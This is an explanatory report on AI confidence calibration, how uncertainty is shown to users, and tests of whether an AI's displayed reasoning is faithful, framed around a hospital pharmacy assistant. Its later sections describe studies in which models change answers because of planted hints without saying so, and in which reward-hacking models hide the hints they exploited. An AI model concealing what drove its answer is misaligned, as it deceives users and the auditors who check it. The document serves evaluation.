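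The table shows the ECE of Qwen2.5-7B after different kinds of training. "Other subjects" are question sets the model didn't train on.

| Training | HotpotQA | Other subjects | Maths | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, plus a second model that predicts correctness | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
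| Calibration reward | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

On other subjects, the calibration reward gives better calibration than the other methods, but an ECE of 0.21 is still poor. A hospital that buys a model trained this way should still test it on its own questions. Adding a training stage before the maths training cut the ECE on other subjects to 0.18, but it also lowered accuracy on them from 50.9% to 43.8%.

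Telling a model to analyse its uncertainty is much easier than training it to do so, but much less effective. When Damani and colleagues gave that instruction to a model trained on right-or-wrong rewards, its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Researchers disagree about how much rewarding calibration lowers accuracy. Damani and colleagues found almost no drop, with 62.1% of HotpotQA answers correct compared with 63.0% after ordinary training. Ma and colleagues found a noticeable drop on competition maths. They show that when a model is overconfident, changes that raise its accuracy tend to worsen its calibration, so a single reward combining the two creates conflicting training signals.

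To solve this, Ma and colleagues apply one reward only to the reasoning and another only to the confidence figure. The second reward compares stated confidence with whether the answer was right and with the share of several attempts that were right. That share is a steadier target than a single result. On five maths benchmarks, the method cut the ECE of Qwen3-8B from 0.435 to 0.128. It was as accurate as ordinary training and 4.3% more accurate than RLCR. They tested only maths and programming, so it isn't clear whether the gain would carry over to questions about medicines.

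Other methods apply a scoring rule differently. ConfTuner (Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the Brier score directly to the probabilities the model gives to each possible confidence figure. It needs graded answers but no reinforcement learning. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) argues that writing confidence as a number in text works poorly, because models use only a handful of values and training can adjust the number only indirectly. Its alternative, CREDO, reads confidence from the model without having it write a number, and had the best accuracy and calibration of the methods compared on maths and programming. A screen that showed CREDO's confidence figure should describe it as a measurement by the software, since it wouldn't be part of the model's reply.

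All of these methods require retraining the model, which the provider usually does. A hospital can ask a supplier whether it has used such a method and request calibration results on subjects outside the training data.

#### Using the internal signal

Miao and Ungar used the accuracy signal they had found to correct the model's stated confidence. For each question, their software uses the signal to estimate the chance that the answer is right, then adjusts the model's activations until the stated confidence matches that estimate. On maths problems, the ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen.

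The method needs access to the model's activations, so it works with an open model on the hospital's server but not with a closed model available only through an interface. It also needs a separate run for the confidence rating, and the reported figures average 50 of these runs per question. An adjustment learned on maths moved stated confidence up and down on trivia and general knowledge too, but Miao and Ungar reported calibration only for maths, so they didn't show that the corrected numbers stay accurate on other subjects.

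#### Abstaining

An adviser can also decline to answer when its confidence is too low. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating a confidence threshold in the question and setting the penalty for errors to match. With a threshold t, a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" earns nothing. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 90%.

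How well this works depends on the quality of the confidence figures. In the invented set of 200 pharmacy answers, the assistant gives 120 at 95% confidence, and 90 of those are right. If it refers every question below 95% to the duty pharmacist, its accuracy rises only from 70% across all answers to 75% on those it still gives. The duty pharmacist gets 80 extra questions, 50 of which the assistant would have answered correctly, and the 30 wrong answers at 95% still reach the counter.

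With corrected figures, those 120 answers would show 75% confidence, so a 90% threshold would make the assistant refer every question. That would be safe but useless. Abstaining could help only if the model's confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. If the model is more overconfident about some subjects, such as recently approved drugs, more wrong answers about them will also pass the same threshold.

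## Showing confidence so that users can act on it

A hospital that has corrected its assistant's stated confidence from 95% to 75% still has to decide how to show it to the pharmacist. The screen can show a number, a phrase such as "I'm not sure", or colour on the doubtful words, either for every answer or only for those with the lowest confidence. Most experiments on these displays found that they changed how people felt about an answer or how they checked it. Few found that the displays improved decisions, partly because a warning helps only people who can act on it.

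### The design choices

| Choice | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Precise, and the hospital can check it against graded answers | People disagree about what it measures |
| Words | Part of the sentence, so hard to overlook | "Likely" has no agreed value |
| Colour or highlighting | Points to a place in the text | May mark doubt about wording, not about facts |
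| One rating per answer | Quick to read | Hides one doubtful dose in a sound answer |
| A rating per claim | Shows where the doubt lies | More to read |
| Always shown | Users can compare answers | Staff may stop seeing it |
| Shown below a threshold | Interrupts rarely | No warning can look like approval |
| Standing disclaimer | Cheap, and needs no confidence figure | Identical on right and wrong answers |

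Research doesn't settle whether an AI should express its confidence in numbers or words. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) cites work suggesting that people find words more intuitive and that even experts often misinterpret numbers. It also cites an experiment in which showing people an AI's numerical confidence improved their performance.

Software can use a confidence threshold to decide which answers carry a warning, or which answers appear at all. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) favours showing doctors only the answers above the threshold, which would give them fewer but more reliable second opinions. In a pharmacy, withholding an answer without a message would be dangerous, because a blank result looks like "no interaction found". The software should show that it has withheld an answer and send the question to the duty pharmacist.

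*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) gives two further reasons to use confidence thresholds carefully. Rewording the request for confidence, without changing its meaning, can shift scores enough to move answers across a threshold. Filtering out low-confidence answers can also remove information about under-represented groups, who may be the patients a pharmacist most needs help with.

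### Hedges in the answer

In the main experiment on hedging, Kim and colleagues gave 404 Americans eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone could search the web, and three of the four groups also saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot, four of which were wrong. In two of those three groups, half of the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

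| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Wanted to use the system (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% (by coincidence) | 74.2% | n/a |

The first-person hedge raised accuracy by almost nine points. The impersonal hedge produced a smaller gain that was not statistically significant. But accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two hedges, so the evidence for using the first person is weaker than it looks. Neither group did better than people without any AI, which is unsurprising given that the AI was wrong half the time.

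The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no clue to which answers were wrong. Their exploratory breakdown shows that people answered less accurately when the AI hedged a right answer. A first-person hedge lowered the share who answered correctly from 92.2% to 89.2% on right AI answers, but raised it from 43.6% to 52.0% on wrong ones. The impersonal hedge had larger effects, lowering the share from 94.8% to 83.1% on right answers and raising it from 32.8% to 48.0% on wrong ones.

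These figures allow a rough calculation of when a hedge is worth showing. If p is the chance that the AI's answer is right, g the accuracy a hedge gains on wrong answers and c the accuracy it costs on right ones, then a hedge helps on average when:

p < g ÷ (g + c)

The threshold is 8.4 ÷ (8.4 + 3.0), or 74%, for the first-person hedge and 15.2 ÷ (15.2 + 11.7), or 57%, for the impersonal one. An adviser that is right 90% of the time would therefore do harm by hedging at random, and should hedge only where it is much less reliable than usual. The estimates are imprecise, and the calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Dispensing a dangerous dose is far worse than making a needless check, so a pharmacy could reasonably set the threshold higher.

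Hedges also led some people to check other sources. In the first-person group, people reported searching the web themselves for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. Most of those who saw hedges thought the system had been unable to answer that question, which is roughly the interpretation a designer would want. A few thought it was avoiding liability or trying to seem human.

### Disclaimers, highlights and scores

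*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three other displays. In the study, 400 Americans answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and counted the beans in two photographs of jars. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers controlled the quality of the advice, which was wrong about half the time on the logic questions.

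One group's advice ended with a fixed reminder to verify it. Another group saw uncertain words in red (token probability below about 37%) or pink (below about 61%). A third group's advice gave reasons for an answer without stating it, so that people had to work it out. The table gives the results for the logic questions where a participant's first answer differed from the advice.

| Display | Followed helpful advice | Resisted unhelpful advice | Ratio |
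|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
| Unstated answer | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |

The ratio divides the share of helpful advice that people followed by the share of unhelpful advice that they followed, so 1 means they couldn't tell the two apart. Only the disclaimer improved it significantly (p = 0.04). This is encouraging because a disclaimer is easy to add, but the result is fragile. Bo and colleagues compared the ratio twelve times across the two tasks without correcting for multiple comparisons, and only this comparison was significant. On the bean jars, no display improved the ratio.

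The same disclaimer appeared on good and bad advice, so any benefit must have come from making people read more carefully. Participants saw it at most four times, whereas a pharmacist would see it hundreds of times a week. Bo and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore a warning that is usually unfounded, and suggest that disclaimers may work best for new or occasional users.

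Leaving the answer unstated made people more independent, but in the bean-jar task it also made them much slower and cut the share who moved at all towards helpful advice from 91% to 67%. A pharmacist with about a minute for each prescription would probably ignore an assistant that left them to work out the answer.

Highlighting got significantly worse ratings than plain advice for accuracy, helpfulness and making people confident. One problem is that it measures how probable each word is, rather than whether the advice is correct. If a model splits its probability between "stop" and "pause", each word gets a low probability even though both are correct. The model may also give "40 mg" a high probability when that dose is wrong.

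*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested how detailed markings of uncertainty should be. In the study, 192 American graduates without medical jobs answered eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini, which was wrong on half of them. One group saw no markings. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or shading on individual words.

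None of the uncertainty displays improved accuracy, which was 65.7% without a display and between 61.7% and 64.8% with one. Shading words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, by similar amounts for right and wrong answers. People may have taken the unshaded text as verified, though the study can't confirm this.

The step-by-step diagram made people check less. They clicked a link in 31.8% of cases, compared with 55.7% without the diagram, and also searched the web less. They did about as well as the others, so checking less did no measurable harm here. It could do harm in a pharmacy, where the link leads to the actual dose limit.

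The single score may have helped people direct their effort a little better, even though it didn't improve their answers. People who saw it reported searching the web for 53% of the wrong answers and 38% of the right ones. Among people who saw no score, the gap was smaller (57% and 48%) and not statistically significant. The three displays used different measures of confidence, so the differences between them don't come from the level of detail alone.

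### When users ignore the signal

People often don't act on useful information about an AI's reliability. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), the researchers told participants that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. After seeing its answers, participants were right only 49.8% of the time, so most would probably have done better by accepting them. Those who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch when the AI disagreed.

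A confidence display can also have an effect too small to matter. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment with about 200 people in which the AI showed either high or low certainty. High certainty raised people's confidence in their own decisions by 0.2 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Explaining the source of the uncertainty did not affect that confidence.

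Users are sometimes right to ignore a confidence rating because it hardly changes. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) found that models acting as doctors rated their confidence in their leading diagnosis 4 or 5 out of 5 in almost every conversation. The average rating was 4.6 for the diagnoses they were least certain of, as measured by token probability, and 4.9 for those they were most certain of. A hospital should check how often each level appears before showing the rating to staff.

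There is little direct evidence on professionals. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts looked at images of blood cells with a model's prediction and an uncertainty score. They agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Some of those predictions had low uncertainty scores, so the experts may have taken the scores into account. The study had no comparison group working without scores. It shows only that expertise and a score together don't prevent over-reliance.

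Older research is more favourable. According to *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a 2020 study found that AI assistance improved medical diagnosis more when it included confidence scores. But image classifiers choose from a short list of labels, so one score can cover the whole output, which is rarely true of a paragraph of drug advice.

### When users misread it

People attach very different probabilities to the same words. In 1951, for example, an official American intelligence estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who oversaw such estimates, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

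The same reader may also interpret the same phrase differently depending on the context. In *Rel-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), people played a trivia game with several AI agents. Players saw only the start of an agent's reply, such as "I'm pretty sure it's...", and not the answer. They could rely on the agent and win or lose points, or choose to look the answer up later for no points. Each of the three experiments had 50 participants.

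Players relied on phrases of moderate confidence about five percentage points more often when the agent otherwise sounded unsure than when it sounded certain. For some phrases, including "I'm pretty sure it's...", the difference was 15 to 20%. Players also relied on moderate phrases more often in maths questions (58.5%) than in law questions (49.6%), although the wording expressed the same degree of confidence.

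An assistant's confidence words can therefore be perfectly calibrated on average and still mislead many readers. European medicine leaflets reduce this problem by printing a figure beside the word. A "common" side effect, for example, is one that "may affect up to 1 in 10 people". The pharmacy could do the same with one or two fixed phrases. Numbers also need explaining, because the chatbot users Warren and colleagues interviewed interpreted percentages in several incompatible ways.

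An AI's tone is a smaller worry than it first appears. In the 2024 version of the paper by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, adding a greeting raised reliance by only 1.68% on average. The abstract of the published version (2025), which covers nine studies with 450 people, links polite openings such as "I'm happy to help!" to 30% more reliance. In the 2024 version, that 30% was the gap between users who differed in how competent they found the agent, which is a correlation. *What's the Difference?* (2026) found that a humanlike or machine-like voice made no difference when people used an AI to diagnose themselves. They were influenced by whether the AI agreed with their first guess, not by whether it was right.

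In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 Americans to read a model's answers and estimate the chance that each was right. With the models' usual explanations, people generally overestimated accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and their estimates barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.59 to 0.60). The models' token probabilities separated them better on the same questions (0.75 to 0.78), so they contained useful information that the explanations didn't convey.

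The researchers then varied the stated confidence and the length of the explanation. People trusted answers more as the wording went from "I am not sure" to "I am somewhat sure" to "I am sure". But they also trusted long explanations, typically of 64 to 115 words, more than short ones of 24 to 34 words, and trusted a bare statement of the answer least. The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones, as their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement.

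When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's probability, people's estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. Participants could recognise a doubtful answer but lacked the knowledge to find a better one, and when they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right only 33% of the time. A pharmacist who doubts an answer can look up the dose or ask a colleague, and the screen should make that easy.

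### When the confidence itself is wrong

Most users don't notice miscalibration. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 people decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Each person answered, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and answered again. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

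A second experiment with another 126 people added help during the practice round. The researchers told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback on every practice answer.

| AI's average confidence | Noticed the miscalibration | Gain in accuracy from the AI | Noticed, with help | Gain, with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 28.6% | 6.5 points | 76.2% | 7.0 points |
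| 70% (correct) | n/a | 11.9 points | n/a | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | 26.2% | 7.2 points | 73.8% | 8.0 points |

An error of ten points in the confidence figure removed about 40% of the benefit of having the AI. Overconfidence led people to accept more wrong advice, and underconfidence led them to reject more right advice. Real models often have larger errors in their confidence. Pharmacists may be no better able to notice these errors, because they rarely find out whether a particular answer was right.

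### When trust falls in right and wrong answers alike

Helping people notice the miscalibration hardly improved their decisions. Participants who learned that the AI was overconfident accepted less wrong advice but also rejected more right advice, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. They had lost trust in the AI's answers as well as its confidence figures, although the answers were as accurate as before. Li and colleagues still favour telling people about miscalibration, but conclude that the main remedy is to correct the confidence figures.

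That is good advice for a hospital. The lookup table that turns 95% into 75% corrects the confidence figure for the pharmacist, who would have to work out a correction for each answer if given only a notice that "this assistant is overconfident".

Milder forms of the same failure appear in the other experiments. Highlighting made Bo and colleagues' participants think less of the advice in general, though half of it was good. First-person hedges made Kim and colleagues' participants less willing to use the system. That was reasonable when the system was wrong half the time, but with a more accurate system, users would miss out on good advice. Suppliers may also resist hedging for commercial reasons, since the people whose ratings train chat models tend to give hedged answers lower ratings.

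The best protection is to warn users rarely, and only about doubtful answers. This requires a confidence measure that can identify those answers, which the corrected figures from the pharmacy's test of 200 answers could not do.

### The pharmacy answer in two displays

Suppose the hospital now gets its confidence figure by comparing repeated answers to the same question, and tests it on 500 new questions. In these invented results, 60 answers fall below the threshold, and 24 of them are wrong. Of the other 440, 13 are wrong. Putting a warning on the 60 low-confidence answers, 12% of the total, would flag 24 of the 37 errors, or 65%. Answers with the warning are right 60% of the time, which is below the 74% at which a first-person hedge becomes worthwhile.

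A pharmacist asks an assistant about a patient who takes 40 mg of simvastatin and needs amlodipine. The assistant wrongly approves the simvastatin dose, and its confidence is below the threshold. The table shows the same answer on two screens.

| Element | Weak display | Better display | Evidence for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | "Happy to help! Yes, the patient can stay on 40 mg." | "I'm not sure about the dose, but it seems the patient can stay on 40 mg." | First-person hedges raised accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8% (Kim and colleagues) |
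| Length | 100 words on how the two drugs work | One sentence, with more on request | Longer text raised trust but not judgement (Steyvers and colleagues) |
| Confidence | "95%", as on nearly every answer | "In our last test, 4 in 10 answers with this warning were wrong." | Overconfidence cut the benefit of the AI from 11.9 to 7.2 points (Li and colleagues) |
| Highlighting | Red on words with a low probability | None | Shading raised agreement with right and wrong answers (Villavicencio and colleagues) |
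| Next step | None | The sentence from the guidance that limits simvastatin to 20 mg, and a button to ask the duty pharmacist | People who knew an answer was doubtful still needed a better one (Steyvers and colleagues) |
| Standing notice | "AI can make mistakes" under every answer | The same notice, during a user's first weeks only | It helped on one task of two, and may wear off (Bo and colleagues) |

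The evidence is strongest for the hedge and for correcting the figure, because randomised experiments found that both affected accuracy, and weaker for the rest. None of these experiments compared "4 in 10" with a percentage or tested a hedge that names the doubtful part of an answer, so using either is a guess about how to prevent misreading. The printed dose limit may help more than everything else on the screen because it openly contradicts the answer, but it depends on the software finding the right sentence.

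The 13 wrong answers without a warning remain a danger, because pharmacists may come to assume that unmarked answers are safe. Kim and colleagues' results are mildly reassuring. When a wrong answer carried no hedge, participants who had seen hedges on other answers were right 43.6% of the time if those hedges were in the first person and 32.8% if they were impersonal, compared with 33.0% for participants who never saw a hedge. But the hedges in that study appeared on half of the answers, whereas a pharmacist would see them on about one in eight. The hospital should not add a green tick or a high percentage to the unmarked answers, because it knows that about 3% of them are wrong.

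## Testing whether a displayed explanation is faithful

The pharmacy assistant explains its warning by saying that clarithromycin blocks the enzyme that clears simvastatin. A pharmacist can confirm in any drug reference that this is correct, but it may still be a false account of how the assistant reached its answer. The model may have replied "No" because the question began "Surely she can't take...", and it would have given the same reply about two medicines that are safe together.

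A correct explanation is enough for a pharmacist checking whether one answer is right, but safety staff who want to predict when the assistant will be wrong need a faithful one. They can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it.

### What a product may show

| What the screen shows | What it has to match | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The full reasoning trace | The steps and influences that led to the answer | The model had already settled on its answer, or used a cue it never wrote down |
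| A summary of the trace | The trace, including its decisive steps | The summary drops the step that mattered |
| A justification that the model writes after answering | The process behind the answer it has already given | The reason is good but played no part |
| Highlighting of influential inputs | The inputs that would change the answer if someone altered them | The colour falls on an input that had no effect |

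Justifications deserve the most suspicion, because a textbook reason is probable text whatever produced the answer.

A trace isn't necessarily faithful just because it comes before the answer, though that order makes it look more trustworthy. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 38% of recent medical AI papers that use traces (16 of 42) treat them as a way to interpret the model. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines a trace as faithful if everything in the prompt that affects the answer does so through the trace.

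### Planting a hint

The best-known test puts a misleading cue in the question and checks whether the trace mentions it. For the pharmacy assistant, it would go like this:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question about medicines and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a cue that points to a wrong option, such as "A senior pharmacist thinks the answer is C."
3. Keep the cases where the answer changes to the hinted option.
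4. Count how many of those traces give the hint as a reason.

Suppose staff do this with 200 four-option questions, each time hinting at an option other than the assistant's original answer. The results are invented.

| After the hint, the assistant... | Questions |
|---|---|
| keeps its answer | 130 |
| changes to the hinted option | 60 |
| changes to one of the other two options | 10 |

If 22 of the 60 traces mention the hint, the raw rate is 22 ÷ 60, or 37%. This slightly understates how often the assistant discloses the hint's influence, because some answers would have changed without the hint. The hint can't explain the 10 changes to other options, which average 5 per option. About 5 of the 60 changes to the hinted option were therefore probably chance too, and in those cases there was no influence to disclose.

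corrected rate = traces that mention the hint ÷ (changes to the hinted option − changes to other options ÷ number of other options)

This gives 22 ÷ (60 − 10 ÷ 2) = 22 ÷ 55, or 40%. The correction assumes that chance changes are spread evenly across the wrong options. If the hinted options are the most likely wrong answers, the correction is too small. Staff can check this by asking all 200 questions again without a hint. If 15 answers change to the hinted option anyway, the rate becomes 22 ÷ (60 − 15) = 22 ÷ 45, or 49%.

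*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), a study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, mostly avoids the problem. It uses maths questions whose answers are whole numbers, with no options to guess from, and keeps only those that the model got wrong in all ten attempts when it had no clue. If the model answers correctly when given a clue, it almost certainly used the clue.

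### What hint tests have found

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added biasing features to prompts, such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert or examples in which the correct option always had the same position. The models changed their answers but didn't mention these features in their written reasoning. They wrote that reasoning because a prompt told them to, so models trained to reason might do better.

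Anthropic tested two such models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint and multiple-choice questions from two academic benchmarks. When a hint had changed the answer, the trace mentioned it in 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so length does not indicate that a trace is faithful. Training that rewarded answers marked correct raised the rates a little and then stopped helping. When such training taught a model to exploit hints to earn reward, its traces mentioned them less than 2% of the time. The study corrected for guessing, though METR doubts that the correction works in every case.

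In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and an AI judge decided whether each trace openly relied on the hint. It judged that 69.7% did overall, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not reliably have higher rates.

| Hint | What the model read | Traces that acknowledged it |
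|---|---|---|
| Earlier answer | It chose this option in a previous conversation | 35.5% |
| Expert opinion | A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags around the question contain an answer key | 69.9% |
| Grading rule | The automatic grader expects this letter | 77.7% |
| Stolen key | Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The sixth hint, which reordered the options so that the wrong answer always came first, changed too few answers to analyse. The two lowest rates matter most for AI advice, because users often mention what they or a colleague already think. If a pharmacist types "Dr Lee says this is fine", the AI may approve because of Dr Lee's opinion but cite only pharmacology in its explanation.

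These percentages depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young also used a second method, which accepted any trace with a matching keyword and sent the rest to three other AI judges. For the expert-opinion hint, it gave 97.3% instead of 53.9%. A trace can mention the professor but then present an argument as the only reason for the answer, and the two methods treat that case differently. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's. Young attributes the higher score to more explicit hints, a broader definition and possible updates to the model. Young did not correct for answers that changed by chance, so the true rates are probably a little higher. A supplier that quotes a faithfulness rate should therefore include the hints and the judge's instructions.

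Models may also be more likely to acknowledge harmful hints than helpful ones. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If a user's own tip led the model to the right answer, that answer would then look like independent confirmation of the tip.

Users often see only the final reply, which is much less likely to mention the hint. A rough keyword count found the hint in about 87.5% of Young's traces but only 28.6% of the replies. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. The reader is misled whether models suppress the information, as Young suggests, or omit nearly everything in the trace simply because replies to multiple-choice questions are short.

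Newer models make the test harder to run because they tend to ignore the hints. METR found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of its hints more than 85% of the time, and that Anthropic had the same difficulty with Claude Opus 4. Ignoring a false hint is good behaviour, but it leaves few cases where the hint changed the answer. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* also examines the cases where the answer stayed the same, which make up 67–76% of its total, and reports that many models fail to mention the hint in those cases too. These omissions are less serious, since an explanation needn't mention a hint that didn't affect the answer.

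### Whether a summary matches the trace

Most users of commercial reasoning models see at most a summary of the reasoning trace. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that these summaries are a small fraction of the trace's length and typically come from a cheaper, less capable model. It also reports that they sometimes omit the main reasoning, and gives the example of a summary that covered only the formatting of an answer to a maths problem.

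A summary leaves out some of what is in the trace, which is itself incomplete. If a decisive hint appears in the trace in 70% of cases, and in the summary in half of those, the reader learns of it in 35% of cases. A deployer can measure this last rate, even with a closed model, by planting hints and checking how often they appear in what the product displays. It needs the full trace to find out where the information was lost, so a buyer could ask the supplier to run the same test internally and report the rates for both the trace and the summary.

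### Cutting, corrupting and paraphrasing the trace

Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic took a different approach in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). Instead of changing the question, they edited the trace and watched the answer. Suppose the assistant writes, "The simvastatin limit with amlodipine is 20 mg. This patient takes 40 mg. That is over the limit, so no." A tester can edit this in three ways:

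- **Cut it.** Stop the trace after the first sentence and make the model answer at once. If it still answers "No" without having written down the patient's dose, the rest of the trace may have been for show.
- **Corrupt it.** Change 20 mg to 80 mg and let the model continue. A model that relies on its trace should now approve the dose, unless it notices the error and corrects it in writing.
- **Paraphrase it.** Reword every sentence but keep the meaning. The answer should stay the same. If it changes, the original wording carried something that a human reader would miss.

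Researchers often summarize the cutting test as one number, the area over the curve. Suppose the model's early answer matches its final one in 60% of cases with none of the trace, 70% with a quarter of it, 80% with half, 95% with three quarters and 100% with all of it. A line through these points has 81% of the graph below it and 19% above it, so the score is 19%. A score of zero would mean that the trace never affected the answer.

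Lanham and colleagues found that models' dependence on the trace varied greatly from task to task. Larger models tended to depend on it less, presumably because they could answer more questions without it.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tried a finer version of this test on 16 leading models, removing one sentence of reasoning at a time, presenting each sentence alone, and shuffling the order. For most general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, removing a sentence changed the answer less than 18% of the time. The paper calls such reasoning "decorative". Most models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning depended more on their steps. The method needs only ordinary access to a model and costs about $1–2 per model and task, so a hospital could afford it.

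The word "decorative" is a bit harsh, because the tasks were judging whether a film review is positive and solving school maths problems. Leading models can do much of that without writing out any reasoning. A careful trace also contains repetition, so the model can often infer what a deleted sentence said from the sentences around it.

These edits test whether the answer depends on the trace, which is only part of faithfulness. A model could follow every step it wrote even though Dr Lee's opinion determined those steps. It could also recall a dose limit instantly and then describe the rule accurately. To find out whether readers are misled, an auditor also needs the hint test.

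Training can improve the scores. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) describes a method that cuts one model's reasoning trace short, has other models continue it to an answer, and rewards the first model for reasoning that the others can follow. This improved results on the tests that use hints, shortened traces and planted mistakes, and also raised accuracy. This is promising because earlier attempts to make reasoning more faithful often made models worse at the task.

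### Changing the input that the explanation calls decisive

Any explanation that names a reason implies that the answer would have been different without that reason. Testing this requires no access to the model's internals and works for all four kinds of explanation. The test also suits the kind of explanation the court suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

Suppose the assistant rejects 50 prescriptions and gives the simvastatin dose as the only reason. Staff lower the dose to a permitted level and resubmit the prescriptions. If 41 now pass, the result matched the explanation in 82% of cases. The other 9 need checking, because a patient who also takes clarithromycin should still get a "No". For that patient, the explanation was incomplete, but the dose may well have contributed to the original rejection.

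Staff should also change things the explanation leaves out, such as the patient's sex, the brand name or the pharmacist's stated opinion. If the answer changes, the explanation has omitted something that mattered. Nobody can test every such input, so it is best to choose the ones whose influence on the answer would most concern the hospital.

Highlighting makes the same kind of prediction with colour or numbers. It is most common in systems that score or classify, such as credit models and image readers. SHAP, a widely used method, divides a score among the inputs by averaging how much each one adds when the others are present or absent. Suppose a drug interaction checker gives a risk score of 0 for simvastatin alone, 0 for amlodipine alone and 60 for both. SHAP assigns 30 to each drug. The arithmetic is right, but a reader could easily conclude that each drug is moderately risky on its own,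 when all the risk comes from the combination.

A saliency map colours the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a model's output. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested such maps by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains its decision should change drastically. Maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method at the time, hardly changed even after the upper layers were random. They mostly traced edges in the image and would have looked just as convincing for an untrained network. Some simpler methods passed, so a buyer should ask which method a product uses and whether anyone has run this check on it.

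### Contradictions that nobody planted

All these tests alter the question, the trace or the model, so they don't show how often explanations are misleading in ordinary use. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, instead looked for contradictions in models' answers to plainly worded questions.

They wrote 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions that compare two things in both orders, such as whether one film came out later than another and the reverse. Exactly one answer in each pair should be "Yes". Fifteen leading models answered every question ten times, reasoning step by step. A pair counted as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

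- the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points;
- across all similar questions, the model leaned towards "Yes" or "No" by at least 5 points;
- the mistakes went in the direction of that lean.

These conditions filter out most ordinary ignorance. A model that simply doesn't know the release dates should do about equally badly in both directions.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
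|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a short reasoning budget | 0.04% |

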